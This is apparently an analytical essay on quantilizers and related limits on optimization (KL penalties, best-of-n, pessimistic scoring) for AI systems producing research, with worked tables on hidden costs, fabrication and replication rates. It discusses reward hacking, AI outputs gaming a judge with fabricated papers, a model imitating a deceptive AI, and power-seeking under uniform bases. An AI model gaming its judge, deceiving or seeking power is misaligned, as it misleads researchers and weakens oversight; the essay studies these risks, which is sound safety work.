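With a perfect judge and the spread seen in citations, moving from the top 10% to the top 1% improves the guarantee if the average hidden cost is below about 8% of an average paper's value. With the weaker judge, the hidden cost has to be below about 0.7%. For the move from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the limits are 1.5% with the perfect judge and 0.07% with the weaker one. The judge's accuracy therefore matters more than the exact value of σ, and is currently the tighter limit on what a quantilizer could add to research.

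A heavier tail would help somewhat. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014), a review of work in statistical physics, describes citations as lognormal for most papers but closer to a power law for the most cited, with an exponent near 3 in one data set. Under that power law, each tenfold cut in q multiplies the average value of the selected papers by about 3.2, whereas under a lognormal the multiplier shrinks as q falls. The limit on cost still rises tenfold with each cut, and the average value would rise as fast only if the exponent were close to 2.

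Business research, by contrast, supports wide search. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) summarises a finding by Azevedo and colleagues that when the quality of ideas has a fat tail, a firm should run small product experiments on many ideas instead of large ones on a few. That advice suits ideas that do little harm when they fail, but it is poor advice when some of the best-looking ideas would do serious harm that the test doesn't reveal.

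Citations are also a doubtful measure of value. Radicchi and colleagues warn that a citation often does not reflect merit and may not be intended to. Citation counts can't go below zero, even though a misleading paper can do net harm. The counts also cover only published work, while a base distribution of attempts would include failed projects. Those projects lower the average, so the best attempts are probably further above the average attempt than the table shows.

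### Tasks outside the base distribution

The probability p belongs to the distribution that the system draws from, which need not match what people can do. In Taylor's Sudoku example, a person and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI can't solve it the way a person does. The AI learns a distribution over filled-in grids by imitating the person. Because it can't reproduce the person's reasoning, its grids look like a person's but are usually wrong. A quantilizer that uses this learned distribution as its base will rarely solve the puzzle unless q is tiny, even though the person solves it easily and the AI could solve it on its own.

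Such cases are common in research. An imitator may reproduce the form of a good experimental paper without the understanding behind the experiment. For a quantilizer built on that imitator, p is the rate at which the imitated papers happen to be sound.

A language model might produce more powerful output if it is prompted for the work of an unusually capable researcher, or if it is sampled many times and only the best output is kept. Adam Jermyn considers both methods in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Each moves the output further from anything a real person was likely to write, and Jermyn warns that at the extreme the model might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Carey makes the same point about prompts in a short forum comment, noting that conditioning on a prompt amounts to quantilizing with q equal to the probability that a person would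 write that prompt. If one document in a billion begins that way, the guarantee allows hidden cost to rise a billionfold.

Jermyn concluded that quantilizers don't make such models much more useful for alignment. One reply was that Jermyn should have compared quantilizers with systems that have no human base at all, since a quantilizer is meant to be safer than those on tasks that need only light selection. Another reply suggested training a new model on the selected outputs, to avoid drawing many samples each time. This would save compute, but it wouldn't avoid the trade-off. If the new model reproduces the top 10% of the old distribution, and a designer then selects its top 10%, an output can be 100 times as likely as it was under the original model.

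The pseudonymous writer itaibn0 made a more sweeping objection in a 2021 post, one of those that GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* lists on the subject. It holds that a quantilizer is equivalent, give or take a few bits, to a maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. That is under 7 bits for the top hundredth and about 20 bits for the top millionth. The argument has two halves:

- Suppose a strategy that takes n bits to specify makes up about 1 in 2ⁿ of the base distribution. The best n-bit strategy then fills the top 1/2ⁿ by itself, unless others do as well or better. A quantilizer with that q therefore performs at least as well as the n-bit maximizer.
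- Draw a long list of strategies from the base distribution using a fixed pseudo-random rule. About one entry in 2ⁿ is in the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first such entry should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. Stating its position takes about n bits, so a maximizer with slightly more than n bits can choose it.

MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with it, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure too.

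The first half depends on a base distribution that favours short programs, and a human distribution need not favour them. A program that copies itself onto other people's computers can be short, but hardly any researcher asked for a paper on deception would submit one. Its weight under a human distribution could be far below 1 in 2ⁿ, and a quantilizer would be correspondingly unlikely to choose it. Commenters on the post made a similar point with a coffee-making robot. Random motor signals leave the robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random signals needs a very small q to achieve anything. If people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time, selecting from the top quarter of their attempts is enough.

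The second half still holds with a human base, and it supports the other sceptical complaint. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 resembles a superintelligence that can only choose among four human attempts. That choice gives it two bits of influence, and it is hard to see how so little could do much damage or cure a disease that none of the four attempts would cure.

### When everything at the top is bad

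Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described ways in which a quantilizer can fail even if it is built correctly. The value of q may be so large that the selection includes too many mediocre actions and the result is mediocre, or so small that every action left has a high cost. The second failure happens at q = 0.005 in the earlier example, where five of the thousand research plans are fabricated and rated highest. In the worst case, the proxy is so bad that the only way to score well on it is to incur a high cost, and no choice of q helps.

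These cases are consistent with Taylor's theorem. If every action in the top fraction q has a hidden cost of C, the base cost k is at least qC, so the limit k/q is at least C. The guarantee holds but is useless here because it permits the full cost C. A designer who had measured k accurately would see this in advance, but an audit can easily miss a cost confined to the top thousandth of actions.

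Research tasks that are too hard for the people attempting them almost automatically produce Armstrong's worst case. For example, suppose a language model without a proof checker rates attempts to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If no attempt in the base distribution is correct, the highest-rated attempts are the most convincing wrong proofs. Since p is zero and f is positive, the ceiling p/(p + f) is zero for every q.

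Armstrong considered selecting actions whose score is within some percentage of the maximum, instead of a fixed share of the distribution. This would exclude the mediocre actions but make it more likely that every selected action is bad. Another suggestion was to arrange the task so that at least one safe action is known to score well, for instance by asking for a single paperclip and leaving suitable tools nearby. There should then be many similar safe, high-scoring actions for the quantilizer to select from. In research, this would mean setting tasks that people have some record of completing.

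### Which research is left

In 2026, AI systems have produced research far outside what a typical human attempt yields. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. It means that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the determinant, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks it went far beyond existing mathematical techniques.

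A quantilizer over human attempts would have had almost no chance of finding such a proof, since specialists had tried for more than forty years without success. Aaronson (2026) observes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs don't even use the large research programme that mathematicians had built around a version of this question.

These results are weaker evidence against quantilizing than they first appear, because the task needed no tolerance for an imprecise objective. Both proofs are in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Stroebl and colleagues call such a checker an oracle, because anything it accepts is correct. With f at zero, searching harder does not draw a system towards convincing mistakes, and a failed search wastes only computing time. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts solving 372 open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's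 *Open No More* (2026) puts this at under 10% of the problems the AI attempted, but the high failure rate matters little when the failures are recognisable.

Human experts can sometimes do the checker's job. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The researchers write that AI generated the main ideas almost without their help, and that they then verified and simplified the argument. They could check a solution that the field had failed to find for decades. Where checking is that reliable, a designer again has little reason to restrict the search.

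Most research has no such check, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that even in programming a wrong answer can pass a finite set of tests. The case for a quantilizer therefore depends on imprecise tasks that qualified people complete reasonably often. Good candidates include drafting a research proposal, choosing the next experiment, designing a test for a known kind of deception and writing a critical review. If one proposal in twenty is good enough to fund and k is one in a million, a quantilizer with an accurate judge could deliver a fundable proposal every time, with at most a one in 50,000 risk of catastrophe.

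Success is just as hard to define when the task is to invent a method that keeps a much more capable AI system honest, but nobody has achieved it, so p may be close to zero while f is not. A quantilizer would probably return a persuasive failure, and a maximizer using the same judge would do so more reliably. Splitting the work into steps that people can do would raise p for each step, but the risks of the steps would add up.

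A laboratory can find out which kind of task it has by measuring p. It would need to measure each task separately, because an average can hide large differences between tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time, which would imply a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries if the problems were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. As with the audits for fabrication, 300 qualified attempts without a success would suggest that p is below 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then succeed less than 10% of the time.

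## The case for other limits: KL penalties, best-of-n and pessimism

Many researchers who want to limit optimization would not use a quantilizer. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), briefly considers quantilizers but says they are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly.

AI companies already use two other limits. When they train a language model on human preferences, they usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, the average log density ratio between the new model and the one they started from. If they don't want to change the model, they can use best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one a judge scores highest. A third limit, pessimism, means lowering an output's score when the judge's score for it is likely to be unreliable.

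### One family of limits

Taylor placed KL penalties and quantilizers in a single family, using a measure called the Rényi divergence. For a policy P and a base distribution γ, the divergence of order α is

D_α = log E[(P/γ)^(α − 1)] / (α − 1)

where E is the average over draws from P. Large density ratios count for more as α rises. At order 1, taken as a limit, the formula gives the KL divergence. At order infinity it gives the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

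Now suppose an agent maximizes its expected proxy score minus a penalty on this divergence. At order 1, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to γ·exp(U/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so the density ratio rises exponentially with the score. Order 2 corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence. The best policy then weights each output by how far its score exceeds a cut-off, so the density ratio rises linearly above the cut-off. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this policy. At order infinity, the best policy is a quantilizer, because penalizing the largest density ratio amounts to capping it. Its density ratio jumps once as the score rises and then stays level.

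The five draft papers show the effect. Draft E, which is fabricated, has the highest score and a hidden cost of 20. In this table, the penalties are strong enough to give every method about the same expected score.

| Method | Expected score | Chance of draft E | Largest density ratio | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty (order 1) | 4.70 | 22.9% | 22.9 | 4.6 |
| Chi-squared penalty (order 2) | 4.70 | 10.6% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
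| Best-of-8 | 4.64 | 7.7% | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 4.70 | 5.0% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The KL-penalized policy is more cautious than the quantilizer by the measure it penalizes. Its KL divergence from the base is 0.75 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), compared with 1.61 for the quantilizer. It makes one rare draft much more likely but changes the probabilities of the common drafts less than the quantilizer does.

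The orders also differ in what a designer has to know about hidden cost. For a quantilizer, the designer needs to know only the average cost k. At order 2, the bound on expected cost depends on the average squared cost, so the designer also needs some idea of how big the rare costs are. At order 1, the bound depends on the average of an exponential of the cost, which one rare disaster can dominate.

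The difference is large for catastrophes. Suppose a policy may diverge from the base by at most 5 nats, whichever order the designer uses. This table gives the highest probability that a catastrophe could then reach:

| Order of the limit | Base probability of one in a million | Base probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| Infinity (density ratio at most e⁵, about 148) | 0.015% | 0.000015% |

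*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation that explains the first row. Raising the probability of a rare output from b in the base distribution to a adds about a·log(a/b) nats of KL divergence. Because b appears only inside the logarithm, making the base distribution a thousand times safer barely helps under a KL limit. Under a cap on the density ratio, the same change makes the result a thousand times safer too.

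### What best-of-n guarantees

Best-of-n is much closer to the quantilizer. It can return an output only if one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's base probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, and the expected hidden cost is at most nk. This argument doesn't depend on the scores, so it covers any rule for picking one of n draws.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. When each output is very unlikely, as a research paper is, its density ratio relative to the base model is n·F^(n − 1), where F is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. The ratio approaches n only near the top of the ranking. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains that a laboratory can estimate this ratio for a particular output using only samples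 from the base model, though the estimate is biased when there are few samples.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cost limit as best-of-n, but its outputs have a higher average percentile of proxy score. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer averages the 95th percentile. Best-of-10 averages the 91st and returns something outside the top tenth 35% of the time. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average, which raises its cost limit from 10k to 19k.

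That may be acceptable for such a simple method. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the chance that the chosen output is truly better than an ordinary draw. They assume only that the judge seldom misorders pairs of typical outputs. But win rate doesn't measure the size of a loss, so a fabricated paper that wastes six months counts the same as an honest one that is slightly below average.

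### Why a weaker guarantee might be enough

Supporters of KL penalties can reply that the worst case rarely occurs. In the first table, the top-scoring draft has the hidden cost. Suppose instead that draft C, the middling one, has it, with the same average over the base distribution. The KL-penalized policy then has an expected cost of 0.31, while the quantilizer's is still 1.0 because it picks draft C three times in four. A quantilizer protects equally against the cost being anywhere, including places a designer may have good reason to rule out.

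The quantilizer is optimal against one kind of adversary, and a KL-penalized policy is optimal against another, which is penalized heavily for concentrating a great harm on a single output. The choice between the two methods depends on which adversary better resembles the judge's actual mistakes.

A judge with a fixed scale also limits how far a KL-penalized policy can move from its reference model. With scores from 1 to 5, the optimal policy can make no output more than e^(4/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model, or about 55 times when β is 1. This bound applies only to the optimal policy, which training may not reach, and a learned reference model has its own problems in unfamiliar situations.

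Experiments on ordinary output quality partly support these supporters' view. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a system optimizes a proxy. Human ratings were too expensive, so they measured true quality with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict which output people would prefer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the "gold" score from the large model.

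For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The score rises to a peak, then falls back to its starting level at twice the peak's value of d. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies trained on more data did better.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though they warn that other training settings might give a different result. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL distance is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

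In a post on the same subject, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. By the arithmetic above, a KL limit of 10 nats would let the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe rise as high as 76%, while best-of-60,000 would keep it to at most 6%. These experiments measured average quality, so they could not have detected such an event.

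Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty does not always protect even average quality. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the base model but are no more useful than that model. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving average quality. They proved similar results for selecting everything above a score threshold, so with heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer would also end up no better than its base as q shrinks.

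The two reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of text found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string found 1% of the time would need over 13 nats of KL divergence to raise its average reward by less than 0.03. Research scores could behave differently. A benchmark that measures how many times faster a program runs can be wrong by an unlimited amount if an agent tampers with the timer, although an AI judge's error on a five-point scale is bounded.

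### Setting the limit from data

A laboratory using any of these methods still has to choose a number, whether β, n or q. Jeremy Gillen, who wanted an assistant for alignment research, proposed calculating q from evidence about the proxy's accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a probability distribution over how valuable each action might truly be, instead of a single score.
2. Test it on fresh actions from the base distribution whose true value people have labelled. This gives an upper limit, B, on its average prediction error.
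3. Use Taylor's argument to limit the error under any other policy. If no density ratio exceeds 1/q, the average error is at most B/q, after adding a constant if necessary to keep errors from being negative.
4. Consider every set of true values that fits this limit, assume the worst of them, and choose the policy that does best.

When error is measured as the average distance between the estimate and the truth, the best policy is always a quantilizer. Gillen instead measures error by the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. With that measure, the best policy sometimes leaves out the highest-ranked actions because their estimated values are too uncertain.

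The amount of optimization then grows as the judge improves. For the five drafts, where the average overestimate η is 0.2, the best guarantee comes from q = 0.2. The best q would be 0.05 if η were 0.05, and 0.01 if η were 0.02. Gillen's method, like the audits for fabrication, will usually miss very rare, very large errors.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do something similar for best-of-n. Their HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the n at which true quality stops rising. In one test, they reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From roughly n = 50 onwards, choosing among the draws at random, with tuned weights favouring high proxy scores, gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top scorer.

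HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but this cannot hold for every pattern of quality. Suppose that, when outputs are ranked by proxy score, the top millionth are good, the rest of the top thousandth are worthless, and the rest of the top tenth are good. As n grows, true reward then rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold in the more usual case, where quality improves with the proxy score up to some point and then declines.

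### Pessimistic scoring

Tuning n is awkward because it controls both how widely the system searches and how much it relies on the judge. Huang and colleagues prove that as n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to draw a good output, but its exposure to the judge's errors can grow with √n, so performance eventually falls.

Their alternative separates the two roles. It uses a batch of draws to estimate the order-2 policy's cut-off, then accepts each draw with a probability that rises linearly with its score. Once the designer has fixed the penalty, more compute cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. Simulating a KL-penalized policy in the same way could take exponentially many draws.

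The practical gains depended on the reward model. Huang and colleagues gave both methods up to 8,192 answers per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics, with a weak reward model, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With a stronger reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic method, because the team tuned that method's penalty but left n at the maximum.

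Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the penalty for each prompt. They estimate how the scores are distributed near the top, then choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared, which amounts to choosing an order between 1 and 2 in Taylor's family. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n instead penalises only the probability in excess of M times the base probability, for some chosen M. A policy that incurs no penalty has a density ratio of at most M everywhere, which is the quantilizer's constraint with q = 1/M.

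It is also possible to correct the score itself. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error from the score before choosing. They trained it only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it there and on two harder sets. For each question, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 answers, and each method of selection picked one. These are the accuracies of the picks:

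| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. This is good evidence that heavy selection with a poor reward model can be worse than none, which is similar to the case for imitation. The result is less encouraging for research, where an excellent paper may also look unfamiliar. The penalty was also sensitive to how well the small network learned. More elaborate networks predicted the features more accurately but were worse at picking answers, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

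Yu and colleagues' method still chooses one of n draws, so the cost limit of nk holds even if the penalty misses every bad answer. A laboratory could therefore use pessimism to improve the typical result and keep n small to guard against the worst one.

### How to build a quantilizer

Supporters of KL penalties can also point out that engineers know how to train with them. In a discussion of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a reader brought up Taylor's paper. One of the people behind the proposal replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

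Sampling requires no training. A laboratory can draw a batch of outputs from the base model, find the score that marks the top fraction q, then keep drawing until an output reaches that score. This takes about 1/q further draws on average. If the batch is small, the estimated threshold may be too high, which makes the real q smaller than intended.

A variant removes that problem by drawing n outputs, ranking them, and picking one at random from the best m. An output with base probability p appears np times on average among the draws, and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of selection, so the output's density ratio is at most n/m. Picking from the best 10 of 100 therefore guarantees a limit of 10k, the same as for best-of-10. The average output is at about the 95th percentile instead of the 91st, but this requires ten times as many draws. The extra draws are practical for research proposals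 but take much more work if each one is a finished project with its own experiments.

Training a model to behave like a quantilizer would avoid those draws, but a cap on the largest density ratio is hard to enforce. A KL penalty is easier to estimate because it is an average, so a modest number of samples is enough. Taylor suggested penalising the largest ratio found in a batch of the new model's outputs, but a batch can easily miss the largest ratio overall. For example, if training has raised an output's probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, its density ratio is 100,000, but a batch of 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of including it.

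Sessa and colleagues train a model to match the output distribution of best-of-n with a single draw. Their training objective, a mixture of KL divergences, does not guarantee that every output stays within the cap of n. They also repeat the process, starting each round from the previous round's model. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, so the limit on hidden cost relative to the original model grows from 2k to 1,024k.

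## Which distribution of human research could serve as the base

Quantilizers, KL penalties and best-of-n all limit how far a system can move from a base distribution, so each is only as safe as that base. MIRI suggests using a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For research, a designer has to decide which humans to copy, and whether to include only their finished papers or also their failed attempts and intermediate work.

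A usable base has to meet four conditions:

- It is specific to the task. A random draw from all human research would seldom address the question the laboratory is asking.
- The laboratory can sample from it, or can at least collect enough examples to train a model.
- Its expected hidden cost, k, is low, and someone has measured k on this distribution and not on a similar one.
- It gives success a real probability, because a base that almost never succeeds forces q down until the bound is useless.

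The last two conditions can conflict, since people who are able to solve harder problems are often able to do more damage.

### Why a uniform distribution fails

A designer could avoid studying human behaviour by using a uniform base, which gives every possibility equal weight. A uniform base over texts is harmless but almost never succeeds, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. A uniform base over outcomes in the world can be dangerous. Turner and Tadepalli prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a quantilizer with this kind of base still tends to seek power, in the sense of keeping its options open.

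Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost can kill Pac-Man at once, or he can survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. An objective assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in one of six possible orders. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 picks the best ending, so Pac-Man survives under four of the six orders. With q = 2/3, it picks at random from the best two, so he is certain to survive under two orders and equally likely to survive or die under the other four.

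Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another. For any objective, the rearranged versions that make the quantilizer favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller by at least n to one. An AI system that keeps running and controls more resources can usually reach many more outcomes than one that is switched off, so the larger set tends to be the one that requires power.

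The theorem is about how many versions of an objective lead to power-seeking, so it doesn't show that any particular research objective does. It also assumes that the base gives every outcome the same probability, which isn't true of human behaviour. If one human attempt in 100,000 involves taking over computers without permission, sampling from the top hundredth of attempts has at most a one in 1,000 chance of producing such a takeover. Under a uniform base where 99% of outcomes require one, k is 0.99, and the bound is useless for every q.

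### How often ordinary research goes wrong

A human base is an improvement only if ordinary research does little hidden harm. Retractions are the easiest sign of harm to count. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined more than 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, about 31,000 of which had been retracted. The retraction rate doubled about every 5.6 years over that period and was 0.12% for papers published in 2021. The rate in computer science was about 4.5 times the overall rate, but that figure may be inflated because databases cover the field's conference papers inconsistently.

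Retractions miss misconduct that nobody has caught, and surveys of scientists find more. *How many scientists fabricate and falsify research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results at least once, and up to 34% admitted other questionable practices. The trade publication Dark Daily reports that in a later Dutch survey of nearly 7,000 researchers, 4.3% admitted fabricating data and 4.2% admitted falsifying it.

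These figures are shares of people, but a base distribution requires shares of papers. If each of Fanelli's 2% fabricated one paper in a career of 50, 0.04% of papers would be fabricated. If they fabricated every paper they wrote, the rate would be 2%. Both rates could be too low, since some offenders presumably don't confess.

Failed replications are far more common than either. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They got a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers, and 13 definitions of success gave figures from 29% to 75%. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because a true finding can fail to replicate if the new study is too small to detect it (Holzmeister, Camerer and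 colleagues, 2026, *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*).

This table turns the rates into Taylor's limit of k/q, treating each problem as something that either happens or doesn't:

| Problem | Rate in the base | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, if offenders fabricate one paper in 50 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Retraction, papers from 2021 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% |
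| Retraction, computer science | about 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Fabrication, if offenders fabricate every paper | 2% | 20% | 200% |
| Failed replication | 51% | 510% | 5,100% |

If 2% of the results in the base distribution are fabricated, sampling from the top 1% gives an upper bound of 0.02/0.01, or 200%, on the chance of fabrication. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this bound doesn't rule out every selected result being a fabrication. The bound is informative only when q, the fraction sampled from, is larger than the base rate of the problem. A designer who assumed a 2% rate and wanted to hold the chance of fabrication to 10% would have to sample from at least the top 20%.

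How close the real risk comes to these limits depends on where the bad papers rank. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers that three earlier projects had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate gained about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Even after the failures became public, only 12% of new citations to those papers mentioned the failed replication. One explanation Serra-Garcia and Gneezy offer is that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results.

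A quantilizer that ranked papers by citations would therefore probably pick unreliable findings more often than chance. Carol Ting (2024) objected on a statistics blog that the citation comparison seems to treat every failed replication as a false positive, which the psychology project had warned against. Holzmeister and colleagues also consider two of the three replication projects too small, so some findings that failed to replicate may be true. But the link between citations and unreliability doesn't depend only on replication results. Before those projects reported, experts had bet on which findings would hold up, and the papers they bet against also had more citations.

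When problems are this common, dividing their rate by q gives a bound too high to be useful. A laboratory should instead move reliability from the hidden cost into the proxy objective, for instance by asking judges how likely each result is to replicate. The betting markets suggest that experts can predict this fairly well. The bound can then cover rarer harms that no judge is looking for.

### Wrong papers, wrong decisions and dangerous knowledge

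A wrong paper may only waste its readers' time. A laboratory that tries to repeat an AI-written result and gives up after two weeks loses those two weeks, even if quantilization puts no meaningful limit on the probability of a fabrication. Many laboratories would accept that loss for a good chance of a useful result.

Acting on a wrong paper can do far more harm. *A New Replication Crisis*, UC San Diego's announcement of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, gives the example of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract it, and by then it had helped turn many parents against vaccination. Other retracted work is also used in practice. Retraction Watch reports that just over 400 U.S. patents cite retracted scientific papers, and that a new flagging system found scores of retracted papers in Cochrane reviews,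 which doctors use to compare treatments.

A public correction may not stop this. Retractions and other editorial notices did not seem to reduce citations to more than 170 articles by one author, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026). That is a single case, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite earlier research that found retraction lowered citations.

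A laboratory has more control over the harm from relying on false findings than over the papers themselves, because it can check a result before using it. Holzmeister and colleagues report an estimate, based on a large psychology project, that a successful replication raised the median probability of a hypothesis being true from 56% to 98%. On those figures, acting only on replicated findings would cut the chance of relying on a false one from 44% to 2%. However, a convincing replication of a result that barely reached significance may need about ten times as many participants as the original study.

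Base cost therefore depends on both what the papers contain and how people use them. The harm that human research has done so far occurred in a world where other people usually read, question and test a result before much depends on it. A laboratory whose AI agents start building on a result within the hour can't assume the same k, even if the papers are identical.

Checking whether a result is correct does not help with dangerous knowledge, which does harm because it is correct. A reliable method for removing a model's safety training does more damage than an unreliable one. Studies of retraction and replication don't count such cases, so none of the rates in the table includes them. Audits are also likely to miss them, as they miss any very rare harm. A designer has to limit these harms by other means, such as choosing tasks carefully and restricting who can read the output.

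### Published papers as a base

Five sources of human research could supply a base, and they differ widely on the four conditions:

| Candidate | Specific to the task | Ease of sampling | Hidden cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Rarely | Easy | Partly measured | Looks too high, because failures are missing |
| All attempts by qualified people | Yes | Expensive | Measurable | Measurable |
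| Full working records | Yes, if collected for the task | Few available | Measurable, including harm done along the way | Measurable |
| Work from a vetted panel | Yes | Small numbers only | Probably lowest | Depends on the members |
| A model prompted for a capable researcher | Yes | Cheap | Unknown until audited | Higher for abler imagined authors, with more risk |

Published papers are the obvious choice because there are so many of them, but few are attempts at a task that somebody set in advance. Authors choose their own questions, sometimes after they know the answers. The Scientist's *Inside the Scientific Community's Research Integrity Crisis* describes a 2026 survey in which nearly 46% of Portuguese researchers said they had developed hypotheses after seeing the results.

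Publication already selects research by a proxy, statistical significance. When Tyner and colleagues extracted every outcome from a sample of 200 papers, about 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Honest research would produce many more null results, so most of them must have gone unpublished or unmentioned. This selection also exaggerates the published findings, because a small study reaches significance only if it happens to overestimate the effect. In Tyner and colleagues' replications, the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

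A quantilizer over published papers selects from work that journals have already selected. If journals publish one attempt in five, a result can be up to five times as common in the literature as among all attempts. If the quantilizer then samples from the top tenth of the literature, the result can be up to 50 times as common as among all attempts. Taylor's bound still holds if the designer measures k on published papers, but it fails if the designer measures k on all attempts and then samples from journals. The two rounds of selection probably also favour the same mistakes, since editors and AI judges both tend to prefer impressive results.

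Publication may filter out some dangerous knowledge, because researchers sometimes keep hazardous results to themselves. The published literature would then be safer in this respect than the full set of research attempts.

A designer can lower the measured cost by leaving out parts of the literature. Venturini and colleagues found that two or three publishers accounted for half of all retractions of papers from 2021, so excluding them would cut the retraction rate by up to about half. Some of the remaining publishers may have low rates only because they investigate fewer complaints.

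### Machine-written papers

Papers written since 2023 pose a further problem because language models wrote some of the text. If machines wrote a share w of the collection, selecting the top fraction q can raise that share to as much as w/q. For example, if w were 5%, the top twentieth could be entirely machine-written. An AI judge might well select something close to this, since developers train language models to write what judges rate highly.

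Machine-written research could be better than the human average, but the evidence on base cost doesn't cover it. Venturini and colleagues' data stop at 2021 because retractions typically arrive about two years after publication, and the papers Tyner and colleagues studied are older still. The argument for trusting a human base relies on society's long experience of what human researchers do, and there is no such record for machine-written papers.

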